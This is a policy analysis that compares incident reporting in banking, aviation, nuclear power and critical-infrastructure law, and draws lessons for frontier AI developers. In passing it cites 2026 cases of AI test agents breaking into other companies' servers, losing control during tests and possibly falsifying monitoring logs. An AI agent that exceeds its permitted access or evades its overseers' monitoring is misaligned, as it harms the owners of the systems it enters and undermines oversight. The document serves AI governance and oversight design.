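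According to Ropes & Gray's *NYSDFS Expands Requirements for Cybersecurity Governance* (2023), a company must report a cyber incident to the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYSDFS) if it must also report the incident to another government or supervisory body, if the incident is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of its normal operations, or if the incident puts ransomware into a material part of its systems. A state-licensed bank that must notify its federal regulator of an attack will therefore usually have to report it to NYSDFS as well.

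New York requires much more than the federal agencies do. According to Thompson Hine's *NYDFS Amends Data Breach and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), a company must complete an online form, promptly provide any information the department requests, and meet a "continuing obligation" to report material changes. If it makes an extortion payment, it must notify the department within 24 hours and explain the payment within 30 days.

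### Europe's staged reports

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, according to Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). The 24-hour limit is meant to stop firms from gaining time by delaying the classification.

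Legiscope's *DORA incident reporting* describes an exception that weakens the reporting deadline. If a firm classifies an incident as major only later, when it has a better idea of the damage, it still has four hours from the classification to report it.

Banks send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed. They send the final report within a month, a limit proposed in the European Banking Authority's *Joint Technical Standards on major incident reporting*.

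| | US bank regulators | New York | EU under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when | the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report | the company determines that a cybersecurity incident has occurred | the firm becomes aware of the incident, and again when it classifies it as major |
| First notice due within | 36 hours | 72 hours | 4 hours of classification, and normally 24 hours of awareness |
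| Content of the first notice | The fact that a reportable incident has occurred | An online form | Basic information on a standard form |
| Later reports | None under this rule | Material changes, and answers to the department's questions | One within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month |

Firms can also voluntarily notify their supervisor of a significant cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) specifies what such a notice should contain. A European bank worried about Claude Mythos could have filed one in April 2026, but Anthropic could not because it is not a financial firm.

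### Duties on suppliers

Third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report on DORA incidents (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). A supervisor that receives reports only from banks will therefore often learn of a failure from a bank rather than from the third party that caused it.

#### The United States

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal agencies regulate and examine certain work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself (Covington, *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers*, 2025). Under this power, the 36-hour rule requires suppliers themselves to warn each affected bank "as soon as possible" once they determine that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, their service for four hours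 or more.

The supplier does not have to contact a regulator or judge how badly the bank is affected. The bank makes that judgment and decides whether its own 36-hour deadline has started. Some commenters wanted to give suppliers 36 or 72 hours to notify the bank, but the agencies thought this was too long for a bank to wait. The supplier's duty to notify the bank applies whatever their contract says.

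The agencies also require the supplier to send its warning to a contact the bank has named in advance. If the bank has not named one, the supplier must notify both the chief executive and the chief information officer. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, by comparison, sat in a public mailbox for almost 36 hours, the time limit for an American bank to report an incident.

An AI developer has this duty only if its service falls under the 1962 act, which covers bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions. A model that checks payments or prepares account statements would probably count, but one that helps staff write emails probably would not. The duty also depends on disruption, so stealing a model's weights or a bank's confidential prompts without interrupting the service would not trigger it, though other laws or the contract might still require a warning.

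The federal regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, cannot examine technology suppliers, including those that provide AI. The GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that Congress consider granting this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. Bank regulators have been pressing banks harder about AI and risks from outside vendors, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

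#### The EU and Britain

The EU and Britain also oversee some critical technology suppliers directly. European supervisors used financial firms' registers of technology contracts to choose the 19 companies on their list, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

None of the 19 specialises in AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a meeting in Paris in early December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland said it was a matter of time, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*.

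Britain designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties (CTPs) in July 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, bringing the total to nine. These companies must report incidents in phases to both the regulators and the affected financial firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

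Neither list includes a company that only develops AI, but Google and Microsoft, which both develop models, are on both lists because of their cloud businesses. Their inclusion gives financial regulators only limited influence over the models. In Britain, oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, not a company's wider operations, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). That oversight would almost certainly not have covered the break-ins by Google's Gemini model during tests in May 2026.

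Pressure to add AI companies to the UK's critical third parties regime is likely to grow. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 per cent of "high-materiality" systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*).

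European banks impose duties on AI suppliers by contract. DORA requires financial firms' contracts to cover incident notice, audits, inspections and cooperation with regulators. In July 2026 the European supervisors published a statement on how firms should manage the risks of frontier models. The statement puts no new legal duties on developers, but it will probably lead banks to scrutinise their suppliers more closely, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*.

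### An invented case: a six-hour outage

Suppose an FDIC-supervised bank chartered in New York has a sister bank in Ireland. Both use the same AI model to screen payments, and neither the EU nor Britain has designated the model's developer. At 9 am on a Monday (all times are in one time zone), an intruder disrupts the developer's service. By 10 am the developer has determined that the outage will probably last at least four hours, and at 10.30 it phones both banks. The service returns at 3 pm.

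| Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to the New York bank | The developer's determination at 10 am | As soon as possible |
| Developer to the Irish bank | Whatever the contract specifies | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Irish bank to its supervisor, first report | It hears at 10.30 am and classifies the incident as major at 1 pm | 5 pm on Monday |
| New York bank to the FDIC | It determines at 2 pm that the incident is reportable | 2 am on Wednesday |
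| New York bank to the state's Department of Financial Services | Its determination at 2 pm that a cybersecurity incident has occurred | 2 pm on Thursday |
| Irish bank to its supervisor, intermediate report | It files the first report at 5 pm on Monday | 5 pm on Thursday, with a final report within a month of the intermediate one |

Every deadline for telling a supervisor falls after the service has returned. The financial rules require only one notice before then, the developer's call to the New York bank, which is a good argument for the duty on suppliers to notify banks. However, the American agencies encourage banks that provide critical services to the rest of the sector to report on the same day.

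If the intruder took personal data, the Irish bank would normally also have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A listed company might also have to inform investors. But if the New York bank had a second model ready and payments carried on as usual, it might not have to notify the FDIC.

### A common format for reports

In that example, the two banks send five reports on one outage to three supervisors, who may ask for different information in different formats. An international bank can have many more supervisors. Authorities developed their reporting rules independently, as BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains.

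In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) finished the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard list of information items for reports on cyber and other operational incidents. According to the FSB (2025), FIRE should reduce the burden on firms that operate in several countries and help authorities communicate with one another.

The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (2025) has 87 items, of which 39 are optional. According to a guide to the format, 19 items are essential in the first report, 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final one. A firm can therefore start with what it knows and add the cause and the lessons later. Even 19 items is far more than the American agencies ask for, so a bank still responding to an attack may prefer to report by telephone.

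FIRE does not change any reporting deadlines. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025) points out that national regulators can adopt it in full, in part or not at all. GFMA (2024), a global financial trade association, had already warned that if only some regulators adopted the format, firms would have to keep their old processes and build new ones alongside them.

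The FSB does not appear to have published a list of authorities that have adopted FIRE, but the Bank of England designed its proposed reporting template to work with the format as far as possible. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a workshop in 2027 will review the progress of FIRE's introduction, and suppliers and organisations outside finance can also use the format.

An AI developer could borrow most of the banks' reporting format, since any authority needs an incident's dates, effects and cause. The developer would have to add the model's name, its task and the limits it broke. If American and European authorities want a shared format for AI incidents, they would be wise to agree on one before each creates its own.

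### Suspicious activity reports

The rules described so far cover harm to a bank's operations. Banks must also report customers who may be using them to commit crimes, a situation closer to that of an AI developer that discovers misuse of its model.

American banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of at least $5,000 involve the proceeds of crime, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that prompt the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. In urgent cases it must also call law enforcement immediately.

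Federal law gives the bank and its staff a safe harbour, so the customer cannot successfully sue them for making the report. The safe harbour does not excuse other failings, such as a bank's neglect of its own controls. The bank may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report, and an unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. This restriction does not extend to the underlying facts. If AI developers had the same rules, Anthropic could still have published an account of the Chinese espionage campaign, but could not have revealed that it had filed a report on it.

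The ban on warning the customer would be awkward for developers, because a hacker whose account is closed can guess why. Banks have this problem too. They may close a suspicious account, but investigators sometimes ask them to keep it open so that investigators can monitor it. A developer that agreed to such a request would let an attacker keep using its model, which is hard to justify while the attacker is breaking into other people's systems.

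#### Too many reports

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks have a strong incentive to file when in doubt, because they can face heavy penalties for failing to report suspicious activity and rarely suffer for reporting activity that turns out to be innocent. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, including failures to report suspicious activity.

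It is harder to say how many of the reports are useful. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent of reports. The true rate of use must be higher, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The group also has an interest in a low figure, since its members would like to file fewer reports. Even so, many reports probably go unread for long periods. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file, which should reduce the paperwork a little.

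A duty on AI developers to report every suspicious customer could easily produce the same flood of reports. Banks can at least use the $5,000 threshold as a crude filter. Developers have no equivalent for conversations about computer security, which may come from a criminal, a student or the owner of the system. A duty to report only confirmed campaigns, or attempts that got past the model's safeguards, would give an agency fewer, better reports. The agency would miss some early signs, but with a small technical staff it might not have noticed them among a million reports anyway.

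### What AI developers could copy

Legislators could apply several of these features to AI developers without licensing them. A short first notice needs only a law and someone to receive it, as does a duty to warn affected organisations through a named contact. Staged reports, a common format and tolerance of honest mistakes would also carry over. A safe harbour would need careful drafting, because the law on suspicious activity protects a bank that reports somebody else, whereas a developer would be reporting its own control incident and its own model may have caused the harm.

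The starting point of the deadline is harder to copy for AI developers. American regulators can let the 36 hours run from when a bank decides that an incident must be reported, because they examine banks regularly and can find out later whether managers delayed that decision. They can also order changes, and a bank that loses their trust may not be allowed to open branches or buy competitors. No agency in the United States has comparable powers over AI developers, so their deadline should run from when they discover an incident.

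Confidential reporting also works better with a standing supervisor. Bank supervisors can use one bank's report to protect others without naming the bank that sent it. This would be harder for an agency that hears from an AI developer once a year.

Britain's regime for critical suppliers suggests that companies can have a permanent supervisor without needing a licence from it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation, yet three regulators now oversee these companies and can expect to hear from them during a major incident. Governments could supervise frontier developers in the same way, but the regime would have to address more than the resilience of services to banks, because most of the control incidents of 2026 did not interrupt any services.

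## How aviation, nuclear power and critical infrastructure report failures

The reporting systems in American aviation, nuclear power and critical infrastructure solve different problems, and frontier AI developers have versions of all of them. Aviation needed pilots to admit mistakes that nobody else had noticed. The nuclear regulator needed to learn of reactor problems within hours. For critical infrastructure, Congress wanted reports of cyberattacks from hundreds of thousands of organisations with no common regulator.

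### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for alerting other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

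The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not penalise pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's circular *AC 00-46F* (2021) explains that this would protect the anonymity of people who filed reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, mostly with FAA funding.

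Reports initially include the author's name. Two analysts read each one within five working days, look for urgent hazards and group reports of the same event. They select some for fuller analysis and may telephone the author with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the author, returns the part of the form with the name and date stamp, and destroys the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The anonymised account goes into a public database.

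The returned slip is the pilot's proof of having reported, which matters if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an earlier enforcement case during the previous five years.
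- The pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The words "should have known" would matter for AI developers too, because a company could not extend its deadline by not reading its logs. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards any report of one to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

#### What the reports have changed

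NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot make anyone act on the alerts, but people often do. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

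The reports also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents this prevented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify the reports, and since people choose whether to file, the totals cannot show how common a mistake is.

Warnings help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA's administrator conceded in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* that the data had contained warning signs, and called the problem "a failure to translate that data into action".

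The FAA is still extending legal protection to people who volunteer information. In October 2026 it made safety information shared through a government-industry group generally exempt from public-records requests, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The exemption does not cover reckless conduct, deliberate falsification or possible crimes.

#### Compulsory notice of accidents

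An airline must immediately report any accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, also lists serious incidents that must be reported even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or an airliner landing on a taxiway. Damage to other people's property must be reported if it exceeds $25,000, while the equivalent threshold in California's AI law is $1 billion.

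The operator must preserve the wreckage and all its records, including internal memoranda, until the board releases them. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but it has to file one on the other listed incidents only if the board asks.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or change the rules. Federal law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, though courts admit factual material from its investigations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that when no independent body investigates, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve reporting under the EU AI Act by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

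Aviation keeps confidential reports separate from accident investigations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine American industries, found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the risk of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes.

### Nuclear power's graded notices

Nuclear plants report quickly and under their own names to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The table gives the main grades as they stood in 2025. President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's rules in May 2025, so some deadlines may have changed since.

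| Deadline | Events that a plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
| 4 hours | An unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, or a press release or notice to another agency about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A seriously weakened safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
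| 60 days | A written report on the cause, the possible consequences and the repairs |

The deadline for most of the urgent notices is counted in hours from the event. That is reasonable for a control room where operators watch the instruments day and night, but it would make little sense for Anthropic's false police tip, because the company discovered it 72 days later.

Plant operators phone the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock. Staff there can question the caller, bring in specialists and ask the plant to keep the line open. The NRC normally publishes these notices within a few days, but withholds sensitive security details. A plant can report an event before it is sure that the event qualifies. If it later decides that the event did not, it can retract its notice, and the NRC publishes the retraction too.

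The written report, due 60 days after discovery, must explain what failed and why, how the staff found out, what the consequences might have been and whether something similar had happened at the plant before. Engineers at other plants can read it.

The nuclear industry learned the value of sharing failure reports from an accident similar to TWA's. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recovered. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure began the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. The operators there had not been told about Davis-Besse. Nuclear plant owners then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares lessons among them confidentially, in addition to the public notices.

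#### Why the grades work

A shift supervisor can usually tell whether an event is reportable because each plant's licence sets detailed limits, such as how long a safety pump may be out of service. The operations centre has competent staff to take the call. The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, who can enter the control room, read the logs and question the staff. A manager tempted to stay quiet about an event knows that an inspector may hear about it the next morning.

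In 2018 the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to drop the rapid notices for events that are not emergencies, arguing that the on-site inspectors already knew about such events. But the notices also inform NRC headquarters, other plants and the public.

Inspectors can also miss problems, so although inspection makes concealment riskier, regulators still depend on honest records. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, after years of warning signs. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the NRC.

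### The 2022 law on critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Covered organisations must report a substantial cyber incident to the federal cyber agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can then help the victim, compare reports and warn others, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

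By law, nobody can use a company's report as evidence in court, sue the company for submitting it or obtain it through a public-records request. Regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action solely on information from the report. But a plaintiff or regulator who gets the same facts from the company's logs can still use them.

A company that doesn't report risks losing these protections. CISA can first ask it for information, then issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department enforce it in court. If the company's response to the subpoena suggests a violation, CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators. Companies therefore have a better reason to report than under California's AI law, which has no safe harbour.

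#### The state of the rule in December 2026

These duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. The rule is likely to take effect early in 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

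The law's breadth is part of the difficulty. Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. More than 1,200 people took part in CISA's meetings on the rule in June, and many public commenters asked for clearer definitions and less duplication of other reporting rules.

#### Whether it covers AI developers

The draft that CISA published in 2024 would probably cover frontier developers. Information technology is one of the law's 16 sectors, and the draft includes companies in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. It would also cover many suppliers of software to the federal government, whatever their size. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that CISA may narrow its definition of covered companies in response to objections from industry and Congress.

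Even if the rule covers a developer, it may not cover a control incident. Under the draft, a company has to report an incident only if the company itself experiences it, it actually jeopardises an information system or its data, and the effects are substantial. A developer would therefore probably have to report the theft of its model's weights. If its own agent broke into somebody else's server, the server's owner would have to report it, and only if the owner was covered, had noticed the break-in and had suffered enough harm.

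The current version of CISA's voluntary form, introduced in November, has a similar emphasis. It asks about malware, hacking techniques, insider threats and the attacker's tactics. Hugging Face could have answered most of those questions in July, but OpenAI would have had to describe its own test agents as the attacker.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

CISA collects reports, but for three years the government had a board to investigate the most important incidents. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, loosely modeled on the NTSB. Its members were officials and private experts, and it had no subpoena power.

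Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about a Chinese group that had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge access credentials and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft. This intrusion was separate from the Russian one that Microsoft reported to investors in January 2024.

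The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company's public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. By November it had told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

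Those questions are a good argument for having an investigator. Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation of its testing breaches, and outsiders depended on its willingness to do so. The board's report also had consequences in Congress, where Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

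The board could do this only because Microsoft cooperated. It was also easy to abolish because it rested on an executive order. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had not finished investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

In September 2026 Arnold and Llerena called for a stronger body to investigate AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Under their proposal, investigators could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation would start only when clearly defined triggers were met, cover only the incident and safeguard some confidential information.

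### One small break-in under the three designs

Suppose a developer's test agent enters a software company's server on Monday 1 June, copies a list of files and leaves. The software company does not notice. An engineer at the developer discovers the entry at 10 am on Thursday 4 June. Suppose also that the nuclear-style rule puts such an event in the category that must be reported within four hours of discovery. The table applies each reporting design to this event as if the design covered AI.

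| | Aviation's confidential system | Nuclear-style notice | CIRCIA, as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The engineer, if willing | The developer | Probably nobody, as the damage is slight |
| To whom? | A neutral body that cannot punish | The regulator's operations centre | CISA, if anybody reports |
| By when? | 14 June, to qualify for protection | 2 pm on 4 June, with a written report by 3 August | No deadline |
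| With what protection? | No name published, and no penalty if the conditions hold | None, though the developer can retract a mistaken notice | Limits on the report's use in court and by regulators |
| Does the software company learn of it? | Perhaps from an anonymised alert | Probably, from officials or the published notice | Only if it notices or somebody tells it |

The nuclear design is clearly the quickest, but officials would have to warn the software company first and delay part of the publication. If the notice named the company before it had repaired its server, other attackers could use the same flaw.

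A reporting system like aviation's might bring out incidents that the developer's managers would prefer to keep quiet. But removing names could also remove the information the software company needs to recognise the intrusion. Its protection for people who report would also have to change, because AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They are more likely to fear dismissal, and the FAA's promise does not bind a pilot's employer.

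The developer could still report voluntarily under CIRCIA. Once the law is fully in force, a voluntary report would get much the same protection as a compulsory one. That might suit a developer that wants to report a failure without giving a plaintiff its own written account of it, but it would not compel a developer that prefers not to report.

None of the three designs directly requires the developer to tell the software company, whereas American bank rules require a supplier to warn its customers.

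### GovAI's proposals

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI brief published on 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara observes that the public had learned of the recent incidents from developers, hacked companies, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already required reports. Most of the brief's seven recommendations have a counterpart in the older reporting systems.

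Governments should require reports of near-misses, and of incidents in training, testing and internal use. An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), also used nuclear power and aviation as models, but covered AI systems only after deployment. A law similar to that proposal would not have covered most of the incidents of 2026.

Kara also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve, both of which airlines already have. Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that developers made the repairs and shared the lessons with the rest of the industry. That would address the failure Bedford described in aviation, where warnings existed but nobody acted on them.

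The recommendation for more reliable "agent attribution" is specific to AI. Investigators can usually identify an aircraft from its wreckage, but Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. If victims could trace an agent to its developer, they could notify the developer and depend less on its monitoring.

GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage candour. A trial is wise because it is easy to get the conditions wrong. If a government copied the FAA's conditions, a developer found in violation once would lose protection for five years. That works for a pilot who makes a rare mistake. But OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, so a developer might lose protection almost at once and then have little reason to report the next case. A better condition might be that the developer has told the victim and preserved its logs.

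#### No agreed list of events

One objection to borrowing from these industries is that AI has nothing like a nuclear plant's licence conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the main developers, says the field's mechanisms are at an early stage. It adds that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and may therefore build systems that do none of them well.

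The federal guidance of October 2026 now defines control incidents and near-misses in terms of the limits set for an agent. A developer writes many of those limits itself and can change them from one test to the next. If a law used the same approach, a company that set loose limits would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

Legislators could avoid this by listing a few events that developers must report whatever they instructed the agent to do, such as an agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission or falsifying the logs its developer uses to monitor it. The aviation rule similarly lists a fire in flight and a landing on a taxiway, regardless of what the airline intended, and regulators have added to the list over the years.

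Such a list would improve on the state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition of a critical safety incident. It also notes that the European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

#### No inspectorate

The lack of inspectors is harder to fix. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research on the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for AI oversight. But those agencies have inspectors who can enter a plant or an airline and examine its records. A near-miss at an AI developer leaves no victim to complain, so without inspectors, a duty to report near-misses would mainly burden the companies honest enough to comply.

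A few resident inspectors at each frontier developer might be enough, since there are far fewer of these companies than nuclear plants. The government would have to find people who can interpret millions of agent transcripts, and pay them well enough to resist offers from the companies they inspect. The inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, which developers guard closely.

Governments could start a voluntary system before they have inspectors, and Hoefer expects even a modest collection of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. But with so few frontier developers, it would be much harder to hide who filed a report than it is for NASA, which can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

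The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, from flight attendants to mechanics. A similar system for AI could take reports from cloud providers, the owners of affected websites and testing firms such as Irregular, as well as from developers' staff. The authorities might then learn from somebody else about an incident that one company wanted to keep quiet.
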